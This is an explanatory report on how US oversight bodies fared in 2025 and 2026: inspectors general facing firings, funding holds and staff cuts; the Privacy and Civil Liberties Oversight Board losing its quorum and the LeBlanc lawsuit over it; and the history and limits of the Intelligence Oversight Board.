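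After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024, Cuffari began reviewing how the Secret Service handles intelligence about threats. An intelligence agency outside his department approved his access to a relevant compartment of classified information. But Homeland Security's intelligence office, which normally gives the briefing needed for access, had refused since September 2025 to brief him. It also refused to brief investigators on a national security case, although the agency that owned the information had approved them. Cuffari called the briefing "purely ministerial," meaning that the office had no decision left to make. The same office was also withholding records he needed for an audit of its counterintelligence work.

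### Money and staff

Inspectors general share some services through their council, CIGIE, which is funded mainly by contributions from their own budgets. In September 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) declined to release the council's money. According to the Congressional Research Service, this effectively shut the council for more than a month. Oversight.gov, which publishes inspectors general's reports, went offline, as did several offices' websites and the pages where people report fraud. Republican senators Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley wrote to OMB about the decision, and OMB released money in November.

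The council's operating budget was only about $15 million in 2025, so withholding a small sum disrupted many offices at once. CREW's *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (July 2026), from a group of nonprofits, opposes a House bill that would abolish the council.

The offices have also shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department had 19 percent fewer staff on May 31, 2026, than in December 2024. From October 2025 to March 2026, these offices issued on average 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. The Education Department's inspector general issued 66 percent fewer audit reports, although the inspectors general of two departments issued more.

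A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of those six months and probably explains part of the decline. The figures also count a review of a single building the same as a review of a whole department. But the three offices that lost the most staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. The Treasury's office lost 31 percent of its staff and issued 55 percent fewer investigative reports. Education's lost 28 percent and issued 54 percent fewer, and Housing and Urban Development's lost 25 percent and issued 59 percent fewer. Inspectors general can choose which investigations to open, so they may cut investigations first when short of staff.

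The administration has cut staff across the government, so the staff cuts at inspectors general's offices do not by themselves show that it singled them out. But it has repeatedly asked Congress to cut their budgets, and Congress has on average declined to do so since fiscal year 2024.

Congress and the public also waited longer for the offices' reports. Those covering the six months to September 2025 took an average of 106 days to become public, twice the earlier average of 53, though the shutdown again contributed. Homeland Security's report took nine months, about five months longer than the law allows. Either the inspector general or the department head can cause such a delay, and outsiders often cannot tell which one did.

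### Vacancies and political allies

Trump fired the inspectors general of 11 of the 13 Cabinet departments that the Partnership examined. The Congressional Research Service describes vacancies in 2025 and 2026 as "persistently high" and attributes them partly to the slow pace of nominations and Senate votes. Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers as confirmed ones and are usually career staff. Some experts think acting inspectors general are less independent, especially when they want the permanent job and might lose their chance at it by angering the administration. In a GAO survey, some inspectors general and their staff disagreed.

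Some of the new permanent appointees came from the departments they now audit. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins before Trump chose her as that department's inspector general, according to Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. She may have to examine decisions on which she advised Collins, though her background does not prove that she goes easy on him. Congress recognized this problem at the IRS and barred anyone who had worked there in the previous two years from becoming its inspector general, but it has no general rule of that kind for other departments. Katz and Alms also described canceled reports and deleted web pages across the government.

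The administration has also put political appointees into management jobs below some inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service calls this "a marked deviation from past precedent." Such a manager could influence which complaints the staff pursue and how they word their findings, even if the inspector general is independent. In March 2026 Trump created an anti-fraud task force that includes inspectors general. Their experience could help prevent fraud, but they may later have to audit procedures they helped design.

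### Hegseth's rules for complaints

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed how his department's inspectors general handle complaints. In a speech to senior officers on September 30, 2025, he said the process had been "weaponized" and promised an end to frivolous and anonymous complaints, repeat complainants and long delays. His written orders called for quicker decisions on whether a complaint was credible. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared the changes would discourage whistleblowers.

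Hegseth had a fair point about delays, because an officer can miss a promotion while a weak complaint remains open. Quick decisions also help people with strong complaints. But a complaint about a secret program may look weak at first because the person making it has seen only part of the program. Employees who fear retaliation may also not come forward unless they can stay anonymous. Hegseth had a conflict of interest as well, because the department's acting inspector general was investigating him when he announced the changes.

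### Complaints about the watchdogs

The White House described the inspectors general it fired in 2025 as partisan, and some Republicans think the system for disciplining inspectors general is slow and biased. That system depends on CIGIE's Integrity Committee. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released in June, found serious faults in the committee's work. From October 2020 to March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations.

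GAO examined five of those investigations, too few to represent them all. They took between 427 and 1,246 days, although the law sets a limit of 150. The committee did not always send Congress the required updates, and some of its final reports departed from the investigators' conclusions without explaining why. One employee had decided alone which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's rules required a lawyer to check. GAO also estimated that 76 percent of cases missed at least one requirement for opening or review. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

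These findings support the complaints about slowness and poor accountability but do not establish political bias. Claims of bias are harder to settle because the committee did not record every recusal. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee said in *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* that they might remove or change the duty to investigate inspectors general. The administration added to the Integrity Committee's problems by withholding the council's money, since both use the same fund.

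Cuffari's case is the main example for both sides. In 2024 the Integrity Committee found that he had abused his authority, mostly in connection with an outside investigation of former employees (Government Executive, 2026). The Daily Signal's *Who’s Watching the Watchdogs?* describes allegations that the committee targeted him, a Trump appointee, after he criticized Joe Biden's border policies. Neither Biden nor Trump removed him. His record is a reason to check his claims about the department, and Congress can do so because his letter includes dates and the names of databases.

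### Reports that embarrassed the administration

Inspectors general still publish many reports. They completed nearly 2,000 audits and inspections in fiscal year 2025 and identified almost $66 billion in potential savings, according to the National Law Review. However, almost four months of that year fell under Biden, and most audits do not threaten a president.

A few reports directly criticized the new administration. On February 10, 2025, the office of Paul Martin, inspector general of the U.S. Agency for International Development, warned that staff cuts had badly weakened controls over $8.2 billion in unspent aid. Trump fired Martin the next day.

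In December 2025 the Defense Department's acting inspector general published the results of the inquiry into Hegseth. In March, Hegseth had sent the timing of strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a private messaging app, that accidentally included a journalist. The inspector general found that he had broken department policy and that his messages could have endangered American pilots, but accepted that he had the authority to declassify information. Hegseth called the report an exoneration and kept his job.

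The Labor Department's inspector general reported harsher findings about a Cabinet secretary. The inquiry began in January 2026 with an anonymous complaint, and investigators interviewed 54 people. The Labor Department OIG's *Report of Investigation* (2026), dated September 3, concluded that Lori Chavez-DeRemer had, among other things, violated the department's harassment policy, mixed personal with official travel and had staff run personal errands. It also found violations by four other officials. Trump had picked Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, to lead the office, so an office led by a political ally can still investigate a Cabinet secretary. But all five officials had left before the investigation ended, though not because of its findings, according to the report. The investigation also concerned personal misconduct, which a president can condemn without giving up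 any policy.

Despite the obstruction, Cuffari's office has continued to criticize Homeland Security. In September 2026 it reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns, a finding the department disputed (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). An earlier classified report questioned whether airport scanners could reliably detect threats hidden in shoes after the department stopped making passengers take them off. Noem testified that the department had carried out all of the report's recommendations, but Cuffari wrote in a memo of March 4, 2026, that he had received no evidence of this (CBS News, *A security warning, buried*). Nearly five months after the report, the Transportation Security Administration had not sent him the required response.

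## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

An inspector general's office can keep working with fewer staff and less money, but the Privacy Board needs three of its five members to open an inquiry or adopt a report. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democrats and kept its one Republican, leaving too few members to do either. The board's staff continued to publish. The lawsuit over the dismissals was still before an appeals court in November 2026.

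### From White House office to independent agency

The 9/11 Commission proposed the board in its final report of July 2004. The commission wrote that the public had given the government "enormous authority" to fight terrorism and that this called for "an enhanced system of checks and balances."

Congress created the board later that year but gave it little independence from the president. Its members originally worked under the president's "general supervision" and served "at the pleasure of the President," and only the chair and vice chair needed Senate confirmation, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the lawsuit over the dismissals.

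White House officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report to Congress and deleted a passage about anti-terrorism programs that intelligence officials had called "potentially problematic." Lanny Davis, a board member, resigned over the edits. In July 2007 he told a House subcommittee that independent oversight "simply was not possible" while the White House treated the members as its own staff.

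Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency the next month. It extended Senate confirmation to all five members, introduced fixed terms and allowed no party more than three seats. It also deleted the language that had members serving at the president's pleasure and placed the board under his general supervision. But it did not add a for-cause removal clause, and that omission is now the central problem for the dismissed members.

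### What the board can and cannot do

The board has most of an inspector general's power to examine programs and report on them. It reviews counterterrorism policies before they take effect and while agencies carry them out, and it may ask for any relevant record. Privacy officers inside the agencies send it reports, which can alert it to programs it did not know about. Its reports to Congress must include dissenting members' views, and it must publish as much of its work as secrecy rules allow.

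The board oversees only efforts to protect the country from terrorism, a much narrower subject than an inspector general's. Since 2015 it has also had no right to information about covert action. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the board can complain to the agency's head. The board cannot issue subpoenas, although Congress considered allowing this in 2007. A majority of its members may instead ask the attorney general to subpoena someone outside the executive branch.

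The board can only advise, so its influence depends on whether Congress, judges and the public trust its account of programs they cannot examine for themselves.

### The two reports of 2014

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting records of most phone calls in the United States. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The board had not exposed the program, but it had had little chance to, since its first full-time chair had taken office only weeks earlier.

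The members then used their access to classified records to examine the program. In January 2014 three of the five concluded that Section 215 did not authorize it and recommended ending it. They found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The other two members disagreed with that reading of the law.

The NSA kept collecting the records for more than a year. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the board that the program did not fit the text of the statute, and in June Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. Along with Snowden's leak and the court's ruling, the board's report contributed to this outcome by giving judges and members of Congress a legal analysis from people who had seen the secret evidence.

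The second report, from July 2014, covered Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which intelligence agencies collected the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. They also collected the messages of Americans who were in touch with those foreigners, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) could search some of the results for information about Americans. The board found the core of the program lawful and valuable. It thought the program would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent," because the agencies had to choose individual foreign targets.

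This time the board recommended tighter rules for choosing targets and searching the data, and the agencies adopted some of them. The report also gave outsiders more information about the program. Walton's opinion lists several appeals courts that drew on the report, including one that in 2019 took its description of Section 702 "in large part" from the board because so many of the procedures were still secret.

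The board's approval of one surveillance program was more credible because the board had condemned another six months earlier. A president who wants to keep such a program can therefore benefit from a board he does not control.

### Losing the quorum

Presidents and the Senate had previously left the board unable to act. The rebuilt board had no members until 2012, because the Senate never confirmed Bush's nominees and Barack Obama was slow to name his own. By March 2017, departures had left it with one part-time member, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). It regained a quorum in October 2018, according to PCLOB's *Congressional Budget Justifications*.

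In January 2025 the board had four members and one empty seat. On January 21 the deputy director of the White House personnel office emailed the three Democrats: Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair; Edward Felten, a computer scientist; and Travis LeBlanc, a cybersecurity lawyer. He told them to resign by the end of January 23 or face dismissal. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that he did not ask the Republican member, Beth Williams, to resign. None of the three had left by the deadline, and the White House dismissed them the following Monday.

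Franklin's time on the board was due to end two days later anyway. Felten, LeBlanc and Williams would then have made up a quorum of exactly three, so dismissing either Felten or LeBlanc would have broken it. The Record later reported that with Williams as its only member, the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that the members had already approved.

Leaving a watchdog without a quorum disables it less visibly than abolishing it, because Congress does not have to repeal anything and the office keeps its name, budget and website. The president can do this without firing anyone, by letting members' terms expire and not nominating replacements. A court may be able to reverse an illegal dismissal, but it cannot nominate members or make the Senate vote on them.

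### LeBlanc v. PCLOB

LeBlanc and Felten sued on February 24, 2025. In their *Complaint* (2025), they argued that the board could not give Congress candid advice if its members feared dismissal for criticizing the executive branch. They also alleged that the "sole purpose" of the firings was to deny the board a quorum, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

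Board members work part time, and LeBlanc and Felten told the judge that their earnings from other jobs meant they were not entitled to back pay. They dropped that claim and asked to return to the board. Money therefore could not settle their dispute, though it might settle the inspectors general's case, *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Walton ruled for them on May 21, 2025. He held that the law protects members from removal without cause even though it does not expressly say so, that this protection is constitutional, and that he could order the board to treat both men as members. LeBlanc's term ran until January 29, 2028. Felten's had expired on January 29, 2025, but a member may stay for up to a year afterward if the Senate has not confirmed a successor. So the two men stood to regain much more time in office than the 30 days that Judge Ana Reyes later thought the inspectors general had lost.

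The government appealed, and on July 1 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Justin Walker, suspended Walton's ruling in the D.C. Circuit's unsigned *Order* (2025). The judges thought the government would probably win because the law governing the board contains no limit on removal. They also held that forcing a president to work with officials he has removed does irreparable harm to his power to supervise the executive branch and weakens the link between voters and the government.

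LeBlanc and Felten had answered that the public would lose a working board. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument in the cases of Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris and had still kept them out of office. They saw "no reason" to weigh the harms differently for the Privacy Board. But there was a fairly good reason to do so, because Wilcox's and Harris's boards decide cases that bind employers, unions and agencies. A member who wrongly stays on one of those boards can affect people's rights, while one who wrongly stays on the Privacy Board can at most vote for an inquiry or a report that the president is free to ignore.

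On July 18, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. The court had scheduled oral argument on the appeal for October 28, but on October 1 it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported. The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

The appeals court returned to the subject in November 2026. On November 13, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the fired members. On November 17, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel had considered the removal of members of "two obscure government boards," one of which was very probably the Privacy Board. The court does not appear to have ruled by early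 December.

By then, even a complete victory in court could not restore the quorum. Felten's extra year had ended on January 29, 2026, so only LeBlanc could return, and he and Williams would make two members. The chance to restore the quorum through reinstatement had therefore passed before the courts decided whether the dismissals were legal.

### Protection that Congress did not write down

The lawsuit raises two legal questions: whether the 2007 law protects the members from removal and, if it does, whether the Constitution allows that protection. If Congress never protected the members, the president could dismiss them under the statute, and a court could decide the case without applying *Slaughter*.

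The members' best precedent is *Wiener v. United States* (1958). President Dwight Eisenhower had removed a member of the War Claims Commission, which decided claims for compensation arising from the Second World War. The law creating the commission did not mention removal, but the Supreme Court held that Eisenhower could not dismiss the member simply because he preferred someone else. Because the commission judged individual claims, the justices inferred that Congress had wanted it to be free from the president's influence.

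Most other precedents favor the president. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the law listed reasons for dismissing a customs official, but the Court held that the president could dismiss him for other reasons because only "very clear and explicit language" could take that power away. In *Severino v. Biden* (2023), the appeals court in Washington applied a similar rule and held that Biden could dismiss a member of the council that runs the Administrative Conference, which studies how agencies work, before the member's fixed term ended.

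The Supreme Court repeated the demand for clear language in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), four days before the appeals court suspended Walton's ruling. *Braidwood* concerned experts who recommend which preventive health services insurers must cover. Their statute called them independent, but the Court held that the health secretary could remove them at will.

LeBlanc and Felten can cite the history of the 2007 law, in which Congress deleted the statement that members serve at the president's pleasure, just after a member had resigned over White House interference. It is hard to see what that deletion achieved if the president can still fire any member at any time. Eleven Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting LeBlanc and Felten. According to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025), the lawmakers argued that removal at will would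 undermine Congress's deliberate decision to put the board outside White House control.

The government answers that officials are normally removable at will, so deleting a sentence that stated this rule does not change it. Congress has also written for-cause clauses into the laws of dozens of agencies and could have copied one. It may have chosen not to for political reasons, since the White House threatened that year to veto similar protection for inspectors general. Saying nothing about removal may have been a compromise that let the board's supporters call it independent and let the president think he had kept his power.

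Walton's reading fits what Congress seems to have wanted, but the appeals court's reading fits the precedents better. The Supreme Court has inferred protection from removal only for bodies that judge cases, and the Privacy Board does not judge cases. In *Collins v. Yellen*, the justices gave the same reason for refusing to extend *Wiener* to the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, who had much more power than the board. Congress could remove this obstacle for future members by adding one sentence to the statute that explicitly protects them.

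### Whether advice is executive power

A clear for-cause clause might still be constitutional after *Slaughter*, which left open the status of bodies that only investigate and advise. Few federal boards fit that description as well as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It does not make rules, judge cases, grant licenses or bring lawsuits, and it has to ask the attorney general for a subpoena.

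Because the board's members do not judge cases, a court is unlikely to infer that Congress protected them from removal. But if Congress protects them expressly, they can cite the board's weakness to argue that they use no executive power and that the president therefore loses none.

The appeals court's July 2025 order favors the president on this question too. The judges called the board's members principal officers because they "report to nobody except the President." But it is doubtful that they are officers at all, since the board's findings are not binding.

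A president could also object that this board is more than an ordinary study group, because its members sit inside the executive branch, read its most sensitive files and tell Congress how his subordinates are doing their jobs. He may reasonably want a say in whom he trusts with those secrets. The *Slaughter* majority's warning about foisting agencies on the president supports this objection. The objection is stronger against the board's right to read secret files than against its right to publish opinions, but those opinions would be worth little without the files.

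### A board of one

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. On April 2 the board's staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), with Williams listed as the only member. It reviewed changes since the board's last report on the subject, in 2023. The staff wrote of the program, "The country is safer with it than without it." They found that in 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA, up from 59 percent in 2024.

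The staff also found that the FBI had largely stopped searching improperly for information about Americans. After Congress tightened the rules in 2024, the bureau's searches for information about Americans fell by about 87 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. In the first months under the new rules, 98.5 percent of searches complied with them. But searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

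The staff's main worry about the decline was that agents might now be searching too little. Government officials had told them that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment for mistakes discouraged agents from running searches, and the staff warned that the FBI could miss threats as a result. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* called this a notable emphasis for a watchdog that had historically focused on misuse.

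Supporters of the program welcomed the report. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, found that the report made "a strong case" for renewal. Critics denied that it was a board report. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that it was the product of one member who put support for the administration first. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report." The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, described it as "a solo publication by Williams." Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, noted that Williams had served in Trump's first administration.

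A spokesperson for the board replied that staff had followed rules for operating without a quorum, which a full board had adopted in October 2024. The members had approved the project that December, before Trump took office, and a footnote in the report states that no quorum voted on the result. This is a good answer to the claim that the staff had no authority to publish, but it does not address the objection that nobody with a different view took part in the final report.

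In the board's previous report on Section 702, issued in 2023, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc recommended that agencies generally get a court's approval for searches about Americans, while Williams and the other Republican member dissented. Readers could compare the two positions and see that both sides had read the same classified files. The 2026 report contained no dissent because the three members of the 2023 majority were gone and no one else remained to write one.

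The findings may still be right. The Justice Department's inspector general had concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be conducting improper searches on a large scale. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the program in secret, had also seen improvement in March 2025.

A newer opinion from the same court may be less favorable. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* notes that, according to lawmakers and congressional aides, the court approved the program's latest annual certification in March 2026. The privacy group EPIC later sued for the court's opinion, which EPIC said described "major compliance problems." Those problems may not involve the FBI's searches. But the staff published their largely positive account only weeks after the court's approval, and the public cannot compare that account with the opinion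 while the opinion is secret.

Despite the report, Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, according to *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By late November the program was continuing only under the court's order, according to EPIC, while members of Congress tried to restore the law. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) had suggested that weaker oversight might strengthen calls to shut the program down. Many other disputes influenced the vote, so nobody can say how much the firings mattered, but a favorable report from a bipartisan board would have been harder to dismiss.

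Williams's term appears to have ended in January 2026, which would require her to leave by January 2027 unless the president reappoints her and the Senate agrees. If LeBlanc loses his case and the Senate confirms nobody before then, the board will have no members.

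## The Intelligence Oversight Board

Trump could disable the Intelligence Oversight Board by replacing its members, leaving their seats empty or rewriting the executive order that governs it. Its members have no fixed terms, so he would not have to defend their removal in court, as he did after disabling the Privacy Board by dismissing members who had such terms. The Intelligence Oversight Board is formally the weakest of the watchdogs, but a president who wants to know about lawbreaking may learn more from it than from an office he distrusts.

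### From Ford to Clinton

In the mid-1970s, official inquiries found that intelligence agencies had read Americans' mail, spied on civil rights leaders and plotted to kill foreign leaders. One of these inquiries, the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford had set up under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, recommended a body close to the president to check whether intelligence work was legal and proper. Ford created the board in response, according to a White House history, *The President's Intelligence Advisory Board*.

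In September 1993 Bill Clinton made the Intelligence Oversight Board a standing committee of what is now called the President's Intelligence Advisory Board. Dwight Eisenhower had founded that older board in 1956 to get candid outside opinions on the quality of American intelligence, while the oversight board reviews whether intelligence work is legal. After Clinton's change, the oversight board's chair had to report to the president through the advisory board's chair. Neither board is guaranteed to last. Jimmy Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981.

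### The case for a board that answers only to the president

A president learns about misconduct in an agency mostly from the people who run it, and they have reasons to play it down. Members of the oversight board run no programs, are unpaid and usually have no agency career to protect. In *President’s Intelligence Advisory Board*, the first Trump White House wrote that the oversight board supplements inspectors general, agency lawyers and congressional committees without duplicating them. It also described the parent board as having direct access to the president and to all the information it needs.

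Confidentiality may help too, because an agency may admit a mistake more readily to a White House panel than to an inspector general who must keep Congress informed. The board also raises no constitutional problem for supporters of full presidential control, since the president can dismiss its members at will.

This assumes the president does not already know about the misconduct and would want to stop it. If an agency breaks the law on his orders, the board can only tell him what he already knows.

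### The Guatemala review

The board's best-known investigation began with a March 1995 letter to Clinton from Representative Robert Torricelli, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. The letter publicized allegations linking Julio Roberto Alpirez, a Guatemalan colonel and paid CIA informant, to two killings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts Senator’s CIA Allegations*. The victims were Michael DeVine, an American innkeeper killed in 1990, and Efraín Bámaca Velásquez, a guerrilla leader who disappeared in 1992 and was married to an American lawyer. By the end of March 1995, Clinton had ordered the board to investigate and told the agencies not to destroy any relevant documents, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported.

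The board published its findings on June 28, 1996, after a government-wide review. Its *Report on the Guatemala Review* (Intelligence Oversight Board, 1996) said the human rights records of two Guatemalan security services were generally known to be "reprehensible". According to Democracy Now!'s *The CIA in Guatemala*, the report concluded that the CIA had knowingly hired informants suspected of assassination, kidnapping and torture. It did not find that any US official was complicit in the abuses. In *DCI John Deutch Statement on IOB*, CIA director John Deutch (1996) welcomed that conclusion. He also accepted that the agency had told Congress too little and paid too little attention to human rights, but noted that the CIA's own inspector general had already found both faults.

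So the president's advisers can criticize an intelligence agency in public if he lets them. Clinton had fairly little to lose, because both crimes dated from before he took office. He also controlled publication, and a staff memo, the National Security Council's *Releasing Guatemala Human Rights Documents* (1996), recorded that he intended to release "all appropriate information" once the board had finished. According to White House papers held by the Clinton Library, the review did not aim to be exhaustive outside the two named cases. A House report was harsher than the board on one point. Deutch summarized the board as finding that the CIA should have kept Congress better informed, while the House report found that the agency's leaders had violated their legal duty to do so.

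### The FBI's reports after 2001

George W. Bush left the oversight board without members for about the first two years of his presidency, according to a UPI (2007) summary of a Washington Post investigation. The board was therefore empty on September 11, 2001, and when Bush authorized a secret surveillance program the next month. However, former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft chaired its parent advisory board from October 2001.

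Even when it had members, the board did little with the reports it received. At the time, it was supposed to inform both the president and the attorney general of intelligence activities it believed might be unlawful. The FBI told the board about hundreds of violations, but the board sent none to the attorney general until 2006 and did not identify which ones were illegal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) later sued for the FBI's reports to the board and received nearly 2,500 pages. EFF's *Patterns of Misconduct* (2011) counted 768 violations reported between 2001 and 2008. More than a third broke the rules for supervising investigations. Almost a third involved national security letters, which let the FBI demand records from phone companies, banks and others without a judge's approval. Almost a fifth violated the Constitution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or other laws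 on investigations. On average, the FBI reported a violation to the board two and a half years after it occurred.

The true number of violations was probably much higher, since the FBI investigated at least 7,000 possible ones in the same period. EFF's estimate of up to 40,000 is less reliable because the group extrapolated it from the released reports and an inspector general's estimate for one type of violation.

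The board's inaction may be partly excusable. A senior FBI official told The Washington Post in 2005 that the vast majority of the possible violations concerned administrative deadlines. The FBI is also part of the Justice Department, so the attorney general had other ways to hear about them. But the released reports also described agents opening password-protected documents without a warrant and false or inaccurate statements to courts, so a board that read them carefully should have found something to refer before 2006.

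Glenn Fine, whom Trump replaced as the Defense Department's acting inspector general in 2020, exposed much more of the same misconduct while he was the Justice Department's inspector general. In March 2007 his office published an audit of national security letters that covered only a tenth of national security investigations. It found that the FBI might have committed as many as 3,000 violations and had failed to report many of them to the board, according to EFF. Fine had a duty to report to Congress and auditors who could examine the FBI's files, whereas the board relied mainly on the FBI to report its own mistakes.

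### Executive Order 13462

On February 29, 2008, seven months after The Washington Post described the board's inaction, Bush replaced its rules with *Executive Order 13462* (White House, 2008). The order made the director of national intelligence, instead of the board, responsible for alerting the attorney general to possible crimes. Evidence of a crime could still reach prosecutors, but now through an official who oversees the intelligence agencies and may have approved the activity in question. According to EFF, Bush also ended the agencies' quarterly reports to the board and its authority to oversee their general counsels.

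In October 2009, Barack Obama restored part of what Bush had removed by amending Bush's order with *Executive Order 13516* (White House, 2009). The board must again forward information about possible federal crimes to the attorney general. The director has the same duty, so the Justice Department can now receive a report from either. Obama also let the board decide what information it needs from the agencies, which Bush's text had left open. The Federation of American Scientists (2009), a research group that follows government secrecy, expected the amendment to strengthen oversight. But the amendment did not restore the quarterly deadline, and agencies must still provide information only "to the extent permitted by law."

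Under the amended order, the president may appoint up to 16 people to the advisory board, none of them full-time federal employees. He may pick up to five of them for the oversight board. He also chooses the chairs and the executive directors who supervise the staff. The order sets no minimum number of members and does not require partisan balance or legal training.

Agencies must report to the board any intelligence activity that may violate the law, an executive order or a presidential directive, and must send a copy of each report to the director of national intelligence. The board decides how serious a matter must be before an agency has to report it. At least twice a year, the director must send the board an analysis of how serious and frequent the violations are and whether the agencies have corrected them. The board may also investigate a matter itself, or ask the director or a department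 head to do so.

The board must tell the president about an activity it believes may be unlawful or break his directives if it also believes that the attorney general, the director or the department head is not dealing with it adequately. It must also tell him about anything it thinks he should hear about immediately. It does not have to report other possible violations. This spares the president a long list of missed deadlines, but an agency may be able to keep a serious matter from him by persuading the board that it has the problem under control.

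### Where a report can stop

One of the FBI reports that EFF obtained was about an investigation of a US person (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident). For three years, agents had failed to notify FBI headquarters of the investigation, although the rules required it. Under the present order, a report about such a case could stop at several points before it reached the president.

The board's review might never begin, because someone in the agency must first notice the violation and admit it. The agency must then decide that the violation is serious enough to report to the board. From 2001 to 2008, the FBI reported breaches of these rules only if it judged that they had "substantially impaired" its ability to supervise an investigation. After someone reported a violation inside the FBI, the bureau took another six months on average to tell the board.

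The board may have no members when a report arrives from the agency. If it has members, they may decide that the agency is already handling the matter, in which case they need not tell the president. They may recommend a correction, but the department head can reject it by explaining why to the board or the president. If they see a possible crime, they must send the information to the attorney general, who also serves at the president's pleasure and may decide not to prosecute.

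A report that reaches the president may go no further. The order does not require him to reply, correct the violation, inform Congress or publish anything. If the agents broke one of his directives and not a statute, he can change the directive. He can also replace the board members who reported the violation. The order creates no rights that a court can enforce, so the person under investigation could not use it to sue.

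Outsiders rarely learn how far a report to the board got. The CIA (2007) has released a letter dated August 6, 2007, in which its inspector general's office told the board's general counsel about an investigation. The file number suggests the case dated from 2004. The agency redacted the subject of the investigation and withheld the enclosure.

### Who sits on the boards in 2025 and 2026

Seats have often been empty when the presidency changes hands. All the advisory board's members resigned when Bush left office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Intel Advisory Board Members All Resigned*. In a second post from 2009, *White House Intel Advisory Board Has No Members*, the group reported that Obama had still not appointed anyone. It also said the board's performance seemed to depend on its members' qualifications, which had "sometimes been minimal," and on whether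 the administration welcomed oversight.

Trump filled the advisory board quickly in his second term. The White House's *President Trump Announces the President’s Intelligence Advisory Board* (2025), published in February, lists 12 members. The chair, Devin Nunes, is a former Republican congressman who was running Trump's social media platform, Truth Social, when Trump chose him, according to Fortune's *Trump taps Truth Social CEO to lead intelligence advisory board* (2024). In 2019 Nunes and two other House Republicans criticized the Ukraine complaint in a letter to Michael Atkinson.

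Other members include Reince Priebus, Trump's former chief of staff; Robert O'Brien, his former national security adviser; Brad Wenstrup, a former Republican congressman; and Katie Miller, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office. The remaining seven are Scott Glabe, Amaryllis Fox Kennedy, Wayne Berman, Joshua Lobel, Sander Gerber, Jeremy Katz and Thomas Hicks Jr. The announcement did not mention the oversight board but included a request that the members ensure that the intelligence agencies advance the president's "America First agenda."

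The advisory board has been active, but its known work concerns the quality of intelligence, not its legality. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports that the board had identified as falling short of professional standards. The board had reviewed hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal CIA review agreed with its conclusions about the 19. One of those reports was about women who recruit for violent white supremacist groups.

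Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that such judgments belong to intelligence professionals, not political appointees (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Joseph Stabile argued in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (2026) that the report on recruitment was sound and that later events had supported it. Whoever is right about the 19 reports, the executive order does give the advisory board the job of assessing intelligence analysis.

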